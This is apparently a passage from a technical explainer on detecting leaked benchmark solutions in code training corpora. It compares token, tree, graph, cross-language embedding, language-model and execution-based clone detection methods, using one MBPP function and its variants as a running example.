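The same procedure on the edited copy leaves 122, 229, 252, 223, 234, 225 and 226. Dolos then computes the similarity of two programs a and b as

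(Sₐ + S_b) / (Tₐ + T_b),

where T is the number of fingerprints in a program and S is the number that also occur in the other program. The two lists have six fingerprints in common, so the similarity is (6 + 6) / (7 + 7), or 0.86. The renamed copy has the same seven fingerprints as the original and scores 1.

The sorting version needs more than nine node kinds, so single digits are not enough. When all 3-grams are counted, it scores 10/45, or 0.22, compared with 25/34, or 0.74, for the edited copy. The few 3-grams the sorting version shares with the original come from the start of the function and from ordinary function calls.

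Schleimer and colleagues prove that if two programs share a run of at least w + k − 1 tokens, selection by windows always keeps at least one fingerprint common to both. That minimum is six tokens in the small example. It is 39 tokens with Dolos's default settings, which are k = 23 and w = 17 according to *Measuring code similarity*, a software developer's account of using the tool to check job applicants' coding tests.

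This matters for short solutions. The MBPP solution has 78 tokens when written out with tree-sitter's node names and brackets, and the longest run it shares with the edited copy is 24 tokens. The two functions therefore share only two 23-grams, out of 56 in the original, and the selection step may discard both. Dolos can find an edited copy this short, but probably not at its default settings.

Dolos also masks less thoroughly than the small example does. Tree-sitter's Python parser gives `True` and `1.0` different node kinds, which Dolos does not mask. This may be why the renamed copy in The Stack scored 93 rather than 100, even though Riddell and colleagues describe the two trees as identical.

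As with MinHash, a copy in a large file gets a low score, because the formula divides by the combined number of fingerprints in the two programs. A search for benchmark solutions should therefore split files into functions first, or score each file by the share of the solution's fingerprints it contains.

Dolos's automatic threshold is also unsuited to training data. It is designed for files that all answer one assignment, where the distribution of each file's highest similarity score should have two humps, one for independent work and one for copies. Dolos sets the threshold where the humps meet. A training corpus mixes programs written for many different purposes, so the searcher has to choose a threshold another way.

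The developer's use of Dolos is closer to a search for leaked solutions than checking homework is. The company collected known answers from public sites such as LeetCode's discussion pages, computed their fingerprints in advance and checked each applicant's program against them. The developer accepts that the tool may miss an applicant who rewrites a known solution from scratch, arguing that this takes nearly as much understanding as solving the problem. That argument is reasonable for a job interview, but a thoroughly rewritten solution in a training corpus may still give away the answer.

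### Graph methods

Token and tree methods are still affected by how a programmer arranged the code. Graph methods try to avoid this by using a program dependence graph, which has a node for each statement or condition and two kinds of arrow. A data arrow runs from a statement that produces a value to one that uses it. A control arrow runs from a condition to a statement whose execution it controls.

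The detector builds such a graph for each program and looks for matching parts. Two graphs match exactly, or are isomorphic, if there is a one-to-one mapping f between their nodes such that an arrow runs from u to v in the first graph if and only if an arrow of the same kind runs from f(u) to f(v) in the second. Nodes paired by f must also be of the same kind.

The graph of the original MBPP solution has four nodes: the input, the condition and the two `return` statements. A data arrow links the input to the condition, and a control arrow links the condition to each `return`. The edited copy has no `else`, but `return False` still runs only if the condition fails, so it has the same control arrow. The copy's graph contains the original's four nodes and three arrows, plus a node for the new assignment, so a detector that accepts partial matches can find the copy.

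Reordering independent statements does not change the graph, and inserting unrelated statements between them adds nodes without changing the existing arrows. *Scalable detection of semantic clones* (Gabel et al., 2008) lists these as the main advantages of graph methods, along with tolerance for equivalent control structures.

Comparing graphs still misses the sorting version. Its `return False` depends on a comparison inside a loop, and its `return True` depends on the loop running to the end, whereas in the original both depend on one condition. The two functions give the same answers, but their graphs differ because each graph describes the method its function uses.

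Graph methods are also slow. Finding one graph inside another is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the graphs grow. Gabel and colleagues reduce the problem to comparing trees. Sargsyan, Kurmangaleev and colleagues, in *Scalable and Accurate Clones Detection Based on Metrics for Dependence Graph*, instead summarise each node's neighbours in a single 64-bit number. Both approaches are faster because they don't compare whole graphs directly.

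### The same structure with a different function

Ignoring names lets a detector find renamed copies, but names often carry the meaning of a program. This function has exactly the same structure as the MBPP solution:

```python
def same_total(data):
    if sum(data) == sum(sorted(data)):
        return True
    else:
        return False
```

Sorting a list of whole numbers does not change its total, so the function returns `True` for every such list, whether or not a number repeats. The function is a look-alike, a program that resembles another but computes something different. The table compares the look-alike and the five copies with the original. The Dolos comparison uses the simplified 3-grams without selection.

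| Program | SourcererCC overlap (0.8 needed) | Longest run of CCFinder-style tokens (of 27) | Deckard-style distance | Dolos-style similarity | Dependence graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatted | 1.00 | 27 | 0 | 1.00 | same |
| Renamed | 0.57 | 26 | 0 | 1.00 | same |
| Edited | 0.87 | 9 | 2.4 | 0.74 | contains the original's |
| Sorts and compares | 0.30 | 6 | 7.1 | 0.22 | different |
| Java | 0.39 | – | – | – | – |
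| Look-alike | 0.71 | 26 | 0 | 1.00 | same |

The dashes mark methods that can compare only programs written in the same language. Maertens and colleagues, for example, require all files in a Dolos collection to share a language, because each tree-sitter parser has its own node kinds.

SourcererCC is the only method in the table that rejects the look-alike, because it keeps the names that the others discard. For the same reason, it is the only one that misses the renamed copy. It also can't detect a swap of `True` and `False` in the MBPP solution, which makes every answer wrong but leaves the bag of tokens unchanged. Running two detectors that ignore different things is therefore more useful than running two that ignore the same things, although a search that accepts a match from either will also collect the false matches of both.

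Some papers on contamination call the results of such methods semantic, as Riddell and colleagues do when they label the Dolos score "semantic-level similarity". Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul explain that Type-1 to Type-3 clones are usually called syntactic and only Type-4 clones semantic. Dolos finds Type-2 clones and many Type-3 clones because it compares the form of programs. Even a score of 100 does not show that two programs do the same job, as the look-alike demonstrates, and programs that do the same job can score low. When a paper uses a tool of this kind to report the share of "semantically" matched solutions, the figure leaves out most solutions that use another method.

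The label is more defensible for graph methods but still disputed. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul credit Gabel and colleagues with the first paper on semantic clones, which defined them by matching dependence graphs. Under that definition, the sorting version is not a semantic clone of the MBPP solution, though it is one if semantic clones are defined by function.

Researchers who study software maintenance have had less reason to worry about this distinction. Jiang and colleagues show two pieces of Java code that read a program's options through a chain of `if` and `else` statements. The two have the same structure, but one turns on different kinds of tracing, while the other controls things such as whether to produce a help page. When similar cases came up in a check of Deckard's results, the researchers were unsure whether to call them clones, but counted them as correct. A developer who wants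 to tidy up repetitive code might also count them as clones, but someone looking for leaked answers would not.

### Code inside comments

Comments do not affect what a program does, and Roy and Cordy found that nearly all the detectors they surveyed remove or ignore them. One of the few exceptions compares only comments and names.

But a comment can contain a solution. Another MBPP task is to find the smallest number of square numbers that add up to a given number. The reference solution tries each square in turn and calls itself on the remainder. Riddell and colleagues found nearly the same function in The Stack, with a slightly different name and most of its lines commented out.

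They compared the two versions using Levenshtein similarity and Dolos. Levenshtein similarity is based on the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, scaled by length. It gave 91 out of 100, because the main differences were the `#` signs and a few characters in the name. Dolos gave 0, because a parser turns each commented-out line into a single comment node, whatever its text says. The condition, the loop and the recursive call never become part of the tree, and Dolos masks the text of the comment, leaving almost nothing to compare.

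A language model trains on the full text of a file, including comments, so it can still learn from a commented-out solution. Riddell and colleagues dealt with this by taking the higher of the two scores for each pair. This catches a commented-out copy if its wording is close to the original, but not if someone has also changed its names and structure. Removing the comment marks and parsing the result as code would let Dolos examine those copies too.

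A parser also misses solutions stored inside strings. HumanEval and MBPP are distributed as JSON files, which store each reference solution as a string. A parser run on a copy of such a file finds strings but no functions. To compare the solutions, a searcher has to extract the strings and parse each one as Python.

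## How can a detector match programs written in different languages?

Most of the detectors described so far cannot compare the Java copy of the MBPP solution with the original, because they rely on both programs using the same tokens and grammar. A detector can compare programs in different languages by converting both to a common form, comparing only features that translation preserves, translating one program into the other's language, or using a neural network trained to give equivalent programs similar embeddings. A searcher can also show both programs to a language model and ask whether they match.

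### Why tokens and trees stop matching

The condition at the centre of the solution is `len(data) == len(set(data))` in Python and `data.size() == new HashSet<>(data).size()` in Java. Apart from brackets, the two share only the name `data` and the sign `==`. Java also declares types, which Python leaves out, so the Java copy has 43 tokens and the original has 27. The gap can be much wider in longer programs. *C4* (Tao, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) trained a detector on contest solutions that averaged 734 tokens in Java and 212 in Python.

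Library functions have different names too. *ZC3* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sorting and printing a list, which uses `asort` and `echo` in PHP, `Arrays.sort` and `System.out.print` in Java, and `sort` and `print` in Python.

Syntax trees can leave out names, but most of their node labels also differ between languages. Tree-sitter's Python tree for the solution contains a `function_definition`, a `comparison_operator` and several `call` nodes. Its Java tree uses `method_declaration`, `binary_expression` and `method_invocation` instead, with a separate label for creating the set. A few labels, such as `if_statement`, are the same. *FSD-CLCD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) notes that the number of nodes also varies greatly between languages, so even two trees with matching labels can be hard to align.

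### A common form for both programs

Some languages can compile to the same intermediate language. C#, Visual Basic and F# all compile to the one used by Microsoft's .NET platform, and C, C++, Rust and Swift can all compile to the one used by the LLVM compiler project. A detector can compile both programs and compare the results as if they were written in one language. This needs no training examples, but it works only when both programs compile and their languages share an intermediate language.

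Python and Java do not normally share such a form. Each compiles to its own low-level instructions, which differ even where the source code matches. For the condition in the MBPP solution, Python uses one instruction to compare the two lengths and another to jump if they differ, whereas Java does both with a single instruction, `if_icmpne`.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LC3*, tested whether such instructions are useful anyway. They extracted the opcodes (instruction names without their data) from Python and Java programs and trained a network to rank programs in one language by their similarity to a program in the other. On a scale where 100 means that every true match came first, the network scored 2.8 with opcodes alone, 60.4 with source code alone and 66.0 with both. The comparison somewhat favors source code, because the part of the network that read it had been pretrained on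 a large collection of programs and the part that read opcodes had not. Still, opcodes seem to improve the results when added to source code, but they can't replace it.

The researchers also had to discard programs that did not compile. The Java copy would be one of them, because it has no enclosing class and does not import `List` or `HashSet`. Anyone using compiled forms to search a training corpus would have to repair or skip a lot of code like this.

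A shared syntax tree avoids the compiler. LICCA, a tool from 2018, converts each language's tree into one with common labels and compares the trees with a variant of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of items that occur in the same order in both. The simplified node kinds from the Dolos example show how this works. If the tool leaves out Java's types and treats `new HashSet<>(data)` as a call, the two programs become:

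```
Python  1 2 2 3 4 5 2 2 5 2 5 2 2 6 7 8 6 7
Java    1 2 2 3 4 5 2 2 5 5 2 2 2 6 7 8 6 7
```

The only difference is that two neighbouring nodes are swapped, because `len` comes before the set in Python and `size` comes after it in Java. The longest common subsequence has 17 of the 18 nodes. The node counts are identical, so the Deckard-style distance is 0. The Dolos-style similarity is 26/32, or 0.81, which places the Java copy closer to the original than the edited Python copy, at 0.74.

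Converting both programs to a shared tree reduces the problem to a comparison within one language, but all the difficulties of that comparison remain. A Java translation of the sorting version would still look different from the original, and a Java translation of the look-alike would still match it. Someone also has to write the conversion for every language. LICCA covers five languages, according to Tao and colleagues. According to *CLCDSA* (Nafi, Kar and colleagues, 2019), LICCA also requires both programs to have the same length and carry out the same steps in the same order. Few Java translations of Python programs would be the same length as the original.

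### Features that survive translation

Translating a program into another language changes its names and syntax but usually keeps the number of loops, conditions and arguments. Nafi and colleagues built their detector, CLCDSA, on such counts. They applied 24 measures that other researchers had used for Java to more than 300,000 pieces of Java, C# and Python code that did the same jobs in different languages. Nine of the measures gave nearly the same values in all three. To compare two programs, CLCDSA lists these nine values for each and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists.

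The table shows the same calculation with six of the 24 measures, chosen because they are easy to count. The last row is for an unrelated Python function that returns the average of a list with the single line `return sum(data) / len(data)`.

| Program | Variable uses | Statements | Operators | Loops | Calls | True or false values | Cosine with the Java copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java copy | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
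| Original | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Look-alike | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Sorts and compares | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Average of a list | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.85 |

Nafi and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, and every program in the table would pass all three. The method finds the sorting version, which the tree methods missed, but only because it accepts almost anything. Counts are never negative, so the cosine can't fall below zero, and it ignores how large the counts are overall. A five-line function also has very little to count. In the researchers' own test, about half of the pairs flagged at the 0.5 threshold were false matches.

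They also trained a neural network to judge pairs from the nine counts, using a collection of 78,000 solutions to about 1,300 programming-contest problems, divided equally between Java, Python and C#. Training can teach a network which differences matter, but it can't restore information that the counts leave out. The look-alike and the original have identical counts in the table, so any method that uses only those counts must treat them the same.

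CLCDSA also filters program pairs using the documentation of library functions. It converts the first sentence of each function's official description to a list of numbers using word embeddings, then computes the similarity of every pair of functions across two languages. To compare two programs, it matches each library call with the most similar unmatched call in the other program and averages the scores. It discards only program pairs that average below 0.5. In the researchers' example, a Java program and a C# program each read two numbers and print their sum. Java's `println` matches C#'s `Write` at 0.82, and `nextInt` matches `ReadLine` at 0.56. The average is 0.69, so the filter keeps the pair.

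This could help distinguish the look-alike from a translated copy. The Python documentation describes `len` as returning the number of items in an object, and the Java documentation describes `size` as returning the number of elements in a list. The look-alike instead calls `sum` and `sorted`, which have quite different descriptions. But the filter has few descriptions to compare if a translated copy uses few library functions, such as one that finds repeated numbers with two nested loops.

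*Cross-language clone detection by learning over abstract syntax trees* (Perez and Chiba, 2019) uses a neural network to learn the features for matching programs. The network first learns an embedding for each kind of token from unlabelled code, then learns from labelled pairs to predict whether two programs are clones. Perez and Chiba designed the method for languages with similar syntax, and Nafi and colleagues note that the tool supports only Java and Python. The method would be a poor choice for finding solutions translated into a language such as Haskell.

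CLCMiner, another early tool, looks for similar changes in the revision histories of two programs. This approach suits a company that maintains the same app in Java and C#, but a training corpus usually has only one version of each file.

### Translating one program first

If a tool can translate Java into Python, a searcher can use any of the Python detectors. A good translation of the Java copy would almost exactly reproduce the original text, so even the 50-character string check would find the copy.

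In *Pathways to Leverage Transcompiler based Data Augmentation for Cross-Language Clone Detection*, Pinku, Mondal and Roy (2023) translated Python programs into Java with TransCoder, a neural network from Facebook that translates between Java, Python and C++. They then parsed both Java programs into trees and compared the trees with a graph matching network, a single-language detector that learns from labelled pairs which parts of two graphs correspond.

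Translation was the weak step. Of 14,708 contest solutions translated from Python, 4,684 (32%) became Java that an ordinary parser could not read, so the researchers used a more tolerant one. The translations also averaged only 14 lines, compared with 55 for Java solutions by human contestants on the same site. Language models have since become far better at writing code, so a new attempt would probably produce many fewer programs that an ordinary parser can't read.

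Even a perfect translation keeps the method of the original. Pinku and colleagues show three programs that check whether a word is a palindrome. The Java one builds the reversed word in a loop, one Python version compares letters from both ends by calling itself, and another needs only `return s == s[::-1]`. Translating the Java loop into Python would not produce the one-line version. A translator may also express the same idea differently. For example, a Java programmer could write the MBPP condition `len(data) == len(set(data))` as `data.stream().distinct().count() == data.size()`, and a translator might not turn that back into the same Python.

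For a leak search, translating the benchmark makes more sense than translating the corpus. MBPP's solutions are few and short, so a searcher could produce several Java versions of each and compare them with the corpus using a Java detector. For HumanEval, the searcher could start from the translations in HumanEval-X. The search would still miss solutions that are in languages the translations don't cover or that use a different method.

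### Learning embeddings from pairs

Tao and colleagues' method, C4, further trains CodeBERT, a language model pretrained on code in six languages, so that programs for the same task get similar embeddings. The training is contrastive, meaning that the network learns from examples of what belongs together and what does not. Without this training, CodeBERT classed every pair in their test as a clone.

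Each training step starts with a program x, called the anchor. The network also receives x⁺, a solution to the same task in another language, and several programs x₁⁻, x₂⁻ and so on that solve other tasks. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

L = −log [ e^(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / ( e^(s(x, x⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ e^(s(x, xⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ],

where s is the similarity of two embeddings and τ, the temperature, is a fixed number. The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to 0, if the anchor is much more similar to x⁺ than to any of the others. C4 uses cosine similarity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

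Suppose the anchor is the original MBPP solution, x⁺ is the Java copy, and the only wrong program is a Java translation of the look-alike. The loss then simplifies to log(1 + e^((s⁻ − s⁺)/τ)), where s⁺ is the anchor's similarity to the Java copy and s⁻ is its similarity to the translated look-alike. The cosines in the table are invented. The column for τ = 12, the value Tao and colleagues report, uses rescaled similarities, and the column for τ = 0.05 uses plain cosines, as Lan and colleagues do.

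| Stage | Cosine with the Java copy | Cosine with the look-alike | Loss, τ = 12 | Loss, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.697 | 4.018 |
| After training | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.681 | 0.000006 |

The loss falls in both columns as the Java copy moves closer and the look-alike moves away, but how far it falls depends heavily on the temperature. The temperature also determines how influence on training is divided among the wrong programs, because each one's influence is proportional to e^(s/τ). At a temperature of 0.05, a look-alike with a cosine of 0.8 has almost nine million times as much influence as an unrelated program with a cosine of 0. At 12, it has only about 7% more. If Tao and colleagues applied the formula as printed, C4's training gave look-alikes little more weight than unrelated programs.

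C4 takes its non-matching programs from other pairs in the same batch. In a batch of 36 pairs, each anchor program can be compared with the 70 programs in the other 35 pairs. C4 skips any that solve the same task as the anchor, because treating them as non-matches would teach the network to separate true clones.

This training needs many solutions to the same tasks in different languages. Tao and colleagues used about 69,000 pairs in C++, C#, Java and Python from two contest sites. C4 reads only the first 512 tokens of a program, which is enough to cover a standalone MBPP solution but not one at the end of a long file. It is also likely to do worse on languages it was not trained on and on code unlike contest solutions.

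C4 was right to match a Python program and a C++ program that Tao and colleagues present as an example of its errors. They blame similar variable names and control flow, but both programs solve the same puzzle, which asks for the shortest time to produce a target number of cookies when a player can buy farms to speed up production. The Python program adds one farm at a time until the total time stops falling, and the C++ program checks at each step whether another farm would save time. Their answers differ only in the number of decimals printed. The dataset treats programs as clones only if they come from the same listed problem, so this pair may have been mislabeled because the puzzle was listed twice, perhaps once for small inputs and once for large ones.

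### Training without cross-language pairs

Matching solutions are easy to find for Java and Python but scarce for less popular languages. Li and colleagues designed ZC3 to learn from clones within each language, without examples of translated programs. It starts from CodeBERT and adds three kinds of training.

In the first task, ZC3 divides programs into snippets of a few lines. For each snippet, the network has to distinguish its neighbours, which are the snippets within two places of it in the same program, from random snippets in the same language. The idea is that a loop that sorts a list tends to have similar neighbours in Java and in Python, so the embeddings of the two languages should form similar patterns.

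The second method uses a classifier that predicts a program's language from its embedding. Training improves the classifier while changing the embedding network to make the classifier's task harder. If this succeeds, the embeddings contain little information about the language.

The third, cycle consistency, trains one function, H, to convert Python embeddings to Java ones and another, P, to convert them back. The loss adds up the differences between s and P(H(s)) for each Python embedding s and between t and H(P(t)) for each Java embedding t. On its own, this loss cannot ensure that the right programs match. If H mapped Python sorting programs to the embeddings of Java text-search programs, and P exactly reversed the mapping, the loss would still be zero.

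The researchers' results suggest that most of the improvement comes from training on clones within single languages. On functions in Ruby, Java and Python, this training raised CodeBERT's average ranking score from about 1 out of 100 to 59, and the three additions together raised it to 66. A network that has learned to ignore superficial differences between two Python programs apparently also learns to ignore many of the differences between Python and Java.

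ZC3 also worked on C, C++, C#, JavaScript and PHP, none of which were in its own training data. However, CodeBERT's pretraining data included JavaScript and PHP, and the other three languages have a syntax similar to Java's. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well ZC3 would work on languages such as Haskell or OCaml, where programmers often use recursion instead of loops. A copy rewritten in such a language with a different method would be among the most likely to escape detection.

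### Searching a mixed collection

A leak search starts with one reference solution and has to rank its true copies near the top of a large collection of programs in many languages. *CCT-Code* (Tikhonov, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) explains why embeddings that work for comparing two programs can fail at this task. In what the paper calls weak alignment, a program's closest neighbour may be a translation, but most of its neighbours are in its own language. In strong alignment, how close two programs are depends only on what they do.

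If alignment is weak, the first hundred results of a search for the MBPP solution could all be short Python exercises, with the Java copy ranked far below them. Searching each language's files separately would avoid this, since the Java copy would then be ranked only against other Java programs.

To get strong alignment, Tikhonov and colleagues used a contrastive loss similar to C4's. The matching programs are accepted solutions to the same Codeforces problem, in any language. For the wrong programs, they preferred failed attempts by the same user at the same problem. These often look very similar to the accepted solution, because a programmer who fails one test usually changes a line or two and submits again. Training on such examples should make the network more sensitive to small differences that change the result.

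This training is useful for finding equivalent programs but may be less useful for finding leaks. A Java translation of a benchmark solution with one mistake in it still reveals nearly the whole answer, but the network learns to separate it from the original. Codeforces also rejects correct programs that run too slowly. If the failed attempts included these, the network would learn to separate some programs that compute the same thing.

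The trained model ranked solutions much better than its starting model, but its score fell from 74 to 35 out of 100 when the candidates came from all languages at once instead of one. It is unclear which languages these scores cover, because the description of the test data lists Python, Java, C#, C++ and C, while the results table has columns for nine languages, including Haskell and OCaml but not C or C++.

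Long files are also a problem for search. C4, ZC3 and the model of Tikhonov and colleagues all read at most 512 tokens and ignore the rest. Lan and colleagues instead cut each program into overlapping blocks of 512 tokens, starting a new one every 384 tokens, and compare every block of one program with every block of the other. Their final score gives 85% of the weight to the highest similarity and 15% to the average of the neighbouring comparisons that exceed 0.5. If no comparison exceeds 0.5, the score is zero.

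Averaging all the blocks into one embedding did worse than cutting the file off after 512 tokens, because the unrelated blocks diluted the matching one. Using the highest similarity of any single block avoids this for long programs, but the Java copy would fill less than a tenth of a block, so a searcher would still have to split files into functions first.

Like ZC3, LC3 needs clones within single languages for training. It also needs a compiler for each language it searches. Lan and colleagues trained it on Java and Python and also tested it on C and C#.

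### Asking a language model

A searcher can show a language model two programs and ask whether they match. If the model can read both languages, this method needs no training pairs, common tree or translator. *The Struggles of LLMs in Cross-Lingual Code Clone Detection* (Moumoula, Kaboré and colleagues, 2024) tested five models this way, pairing Java programs with programs in ten other languages, including C, Python, Rust and OCaml. The models are far out of date (the best was GPT-3.5 Turbo), so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The effect of the prompt's wording is more likely to remain relevant.

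In the simplest prompt, the researchers asked whether two programs were clones, regardless of language. GPT-3.5 identified only 21% of the true pairs among solutions to contest problems. Some models answered confidently that programs in different languages could not be clones. The researchers then dropped the word "clone" and asked whether the programs performed a similar task, given their overall structure and logic. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 identified 66% of the true pairs and still made almost no false matches. The new wording also reduced the differences between language pairs. With the first prompt, the model had done much better on Java and C than on Java and Go.

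Another prompt had the model describe each program in English, as a common form, and then compare the two descriptions. With this prompt, the model found only 27% of the true pairs, perhaps because a short description leaves out the details that identify a task.

Asking whether two programs perform a "similar task" can produce false matches in a leak search. A function that lists the repeated numbers in a list performs a similar task to the MBPP solution but is not a copy. A searcher would do better to ask whether both programs return the same result for every allowed input, or whether one reveals the answer to the other's task. These two questions can have different answers. For example, the translated solution that contains one mistake can return a different result for some inputs and still reveal the answer.

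Moumoula and colleagues got their best results by combining embeddings with a simple classifier. They embedded each program with a general-purpose OpenAI model, took the absolute difference between the two embeddings in each pair, and trained the classifier to recognise true pairs from these differences. This method beat GPT-3.5 by a wide margin. But they deliberately built the false pairs from tasks with very different descriptions, and they acknowledge that the test included few near misses. The test therefore provides little evidence about near misses, where a model that follows a program's steps should have the greatest advantage over one that compares embeddings.

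An embedding model processes each program once, and comparing the resulting embeddings takes little compute. A language model has to process both programs again for every new pair, so in a large corpus it is practical only for pairs already selected by a method that needs less compute.

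## Can running two programs show that they do the same thing?

The token, tree and graph methods miss the sorting version of the MBPP solution because it shares little with the original except its outputs. A searcher can compare those outputs directly by running both programs on the same inputs. A single mismatch proves that the programs differ, but matching outputs are weaker evidence because the programs may still produce different outputs on an input that nobody tried.

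### What counts as the same

Two programs P and Q are functionally equivalent if P(x) = Q(x) for every allowed input x. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) lists four things to settle before applying this definition: which inputs are allowed, which behaviour to compare, what to assume about outside dependencies and stored data, and how to treat programs that run too long.

These choices matter even for the MBPP solution. On lists of integers, the original and the sorting version always agree. On `[1, "a"]`, the original returns `True`, but the sorting version crashes because Python cannot order a number and a string. On `[[1], [2]]`, the original crashes instead, because a Python set cannot hold lists. The renamed copy returns 1.0, so it is equivalent only if 1.0 and `True` count as the same output. The Java copy accepts only 32-bit integers, so a comparison has to exclude integers outside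 that range.

### Why no algorithm can always decide

A short argument shows why Rice's theorem rules out a perfect equivalence checker. Suppose such a checker existed. Take any program `a` and any input `i`, and write this function:

```python
def t(data):
    a(i)
    return test_distinct(data)
```

If `a` eventually stops on `i`, `t` gives the same answers as the MBPP solution; otherwise, `t` never returns. The checker's result for the two functions would therefore show whether `a` stops on `i`. No algorithm can decide this for every program and input, which is known as the halting problem, so the checker cannot exist.

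The theorem does not rule out deciding whether a particular pair of programs is equivalent, but the general problem is hard even if every program stops. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) notes that exact equivalence is coNP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Testing every input is rarely practical either, since there are about 10⁹⁶ lists of ten 32-bit integers.

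### How much matching outputs prove

If two programs disagree on a share δ of the inputs, a tester who draws m inputs at random has a (1 − δ)^m chance of missing the difference. With 256 inputs, the tester misses a 1% difference about 8% of the time and a 5% difference about twice in a million. The same paper argues that most real defects affect a sizable share of inputs, and that a few hundred random tests are therefore enough.

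However, that share depends on how the tester draws the inputs. The MBPP solution and a function that always returns `True` differ only on lists that contain a repeat. If each test list has five digits from 0 to 9, about 70% of the lists contain a repeat, and the first test will probably expose the difference. If the five numbers come from the full 32-bit range, only about one list in 430 million contains a repeat, and 256 tests will almost certainly miss the difference. In a similar pair from *LongHarness Bench* (2026), one program counts the values greater than or equal to a target and the other counts only the greater values, so their outputs differ only when the input contains the target.

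Developers of translation tools often choose test inputs badly. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, re-tested programs that eleven systems had translated with language models. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 defective translations, 81 of them without ever comparing the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. For example, one C function computes the hexagonal numbers, n(2n − 1), but its translation computes n². The two agree at n = 0 and n = 1 but give 15 and 9 at n = 3. A formal proof tool had also passed this translation because, as set up, it never reached the line that compares the results.

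### Proof in restricted cases

A valid proof covers every allowed input. The proof for the original and the sorting version is short because it only has to show that each returns `False` exactly when a number repeats.

Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked five language models to write arguments that two programs are equivalent, in a form that software can check. Each step is a claim about two fragments, one from each program, that if one relation between their variables holds before the fragments run, another holds afterwards. The software checks each step and whether the steps fit together.

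One pair contains two versions of a loop that draws the Mandelbrot set. The first resets x and y after each pixel, and the second resets them before the next pixel. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but its explanation wrongly claimed that x and y have the same values in both programs at the start of every pass through the outer loop. The values can differ after the first program has reset them and before the second has. To write a proof that passed, the model had to describe that interval as a separate case.

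With one attempt, the models produced acceptable proofs for 56.4% of 200 equivalent pairs. When they could revise their proofs using the checker's error messages, this rose to 80%, and the two best models exceeded 97%. All the programs were in two small languages invented for the test. A leak search would need similar rules for Python's sets, Java's streams and many libraries. A failed proof also does not show that two programs differ. For now, proof is better suited to checking a few important matches than to finding them.

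A language model's answer without a proof is less reliable. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, tested models on human-written contest programs. OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, classified 80% of the equivalent Python pairs and 93% of the non-equivalent ones correctly, and its answers varied when the researchers repeated a question. The researchers counted two programs as equivalent if both passed all of a problem's tests, so their answer key also relies on running code.

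### SLACC, step by step

*SLACC* (Mathew, Parnin and Stolee, 2020) presents a tool that finds Java and Python clones by running the code. The tool first cuts functions into snippets of at least two consecutive statements, including statements inside loops and conditions, so it can find a copy in the middle of a longer function.

Next, SLACC turns each snippet into a function. Variables that the snippet uses but does not define become arguments, and each variable it sets can become the return value of a separate function. Two programmers may list the same arguments in a different order, so SLACC makes a version for every order. Five arguments give 120 versions, and SLACC skips snippets with more than five.

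SLACC then generates 256 inputs for each combination of argument types. It collects the constants in the source code and picks mostly values near them. For example, if a program treats numbers above 65 differently, inputs near 65 are more likely to reveal this than numbers drawn from the full 32-bit range. Functions with the same argument types receive the same inputs, so their outputs can be compared.

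Finally, the tool runs every function under a time limit and groups those with matching outputs. The similarity of two functions is the share of inputs on which they return the same value. In one example, a Java function takes items from two arrays in turn and appends any left over. A Python version uses `zip`, which stops at the end of the shorter list. Both turn `[2, 3]` and `[4, 5]` into 2, 4, 3, 5. Given `[2, 3]` and `[4]`, the Java version returns 2, 4, 3 and the Python version returns only 2, 4, so their similarity on these two inputs is 0.5. SLACC required a similarity of 1.0 in the experiments, so a function joined a cluster only if it agreed with the cluster's first member on every input.

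The researchers ran the tool on 170 Java and 77 Python solutions to four problems from Google's Code Jam contest. The solutions yielded 36,403 functions and 34 clusters that contained both languages. To check the clusters, the researchers ran the functions on 256 new inputs and rejected any cluster whose members no longer belonged together. They kept 32, a precision of 94.1%. One of these matches a Java loop that finds the smallest number in an array with a Python function that just calls `min`.

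With only 34 clusters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 98%. The check also repeated the same kind of testing, so both rounds could miss a rare difference. Testing with more inputs made false clusters much less common. On the Java functions, an average of 184 out of 218 clusters were false with eight inputs, compared with 50 out of 632 with 256 inputs.

Mathew and colleagues did not measure recall, but two of them did a year later in *Cross-language code search using static and dynamic analyses* (Mathew and Stolee, 2021). They tested SLACC on solutions from the contest site AtCoder and counted two programs as a true match if they solved the same problem. By this stricter standard, precision was 66% and recall only 19%. They attribute the low recall to SLACC's need for code that runs, and also criticise its "large runtime". SLACC could run only 9% of the files in BigCloneBench,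 a collection of Java files from open-source projects, because the rest depended on external libraries.

### Adding text and structure

Mathew and Stolee designed a search tool, COSAL, that can also rank code it cannot run. It gives each candidate three scores. The first is the share of words in names and comments that the query and the candidate have in common. The second is the number of edits needed to turn one syntax tree into the other, after COSAL converts both languages to a common tree format. The third is SLACC's comparison of outputs.

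COSAL ranks candidates by non-dominated sorting instead of averaging their three scores. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. If each is better on at least one score, COSAL prefers the one whose winning score is closer to the best possible value.

In one example, the query is a Java loop that lists the even numbers below a limit. A Python loop that lists the odd numbers has a syntax tree only one edit away from the query's. A one-line Python function that lists the even numbers is seven edits away, but it shares the word "max" with the query and gives the same outputs. The one-line function ranks first because its output score is perfect.

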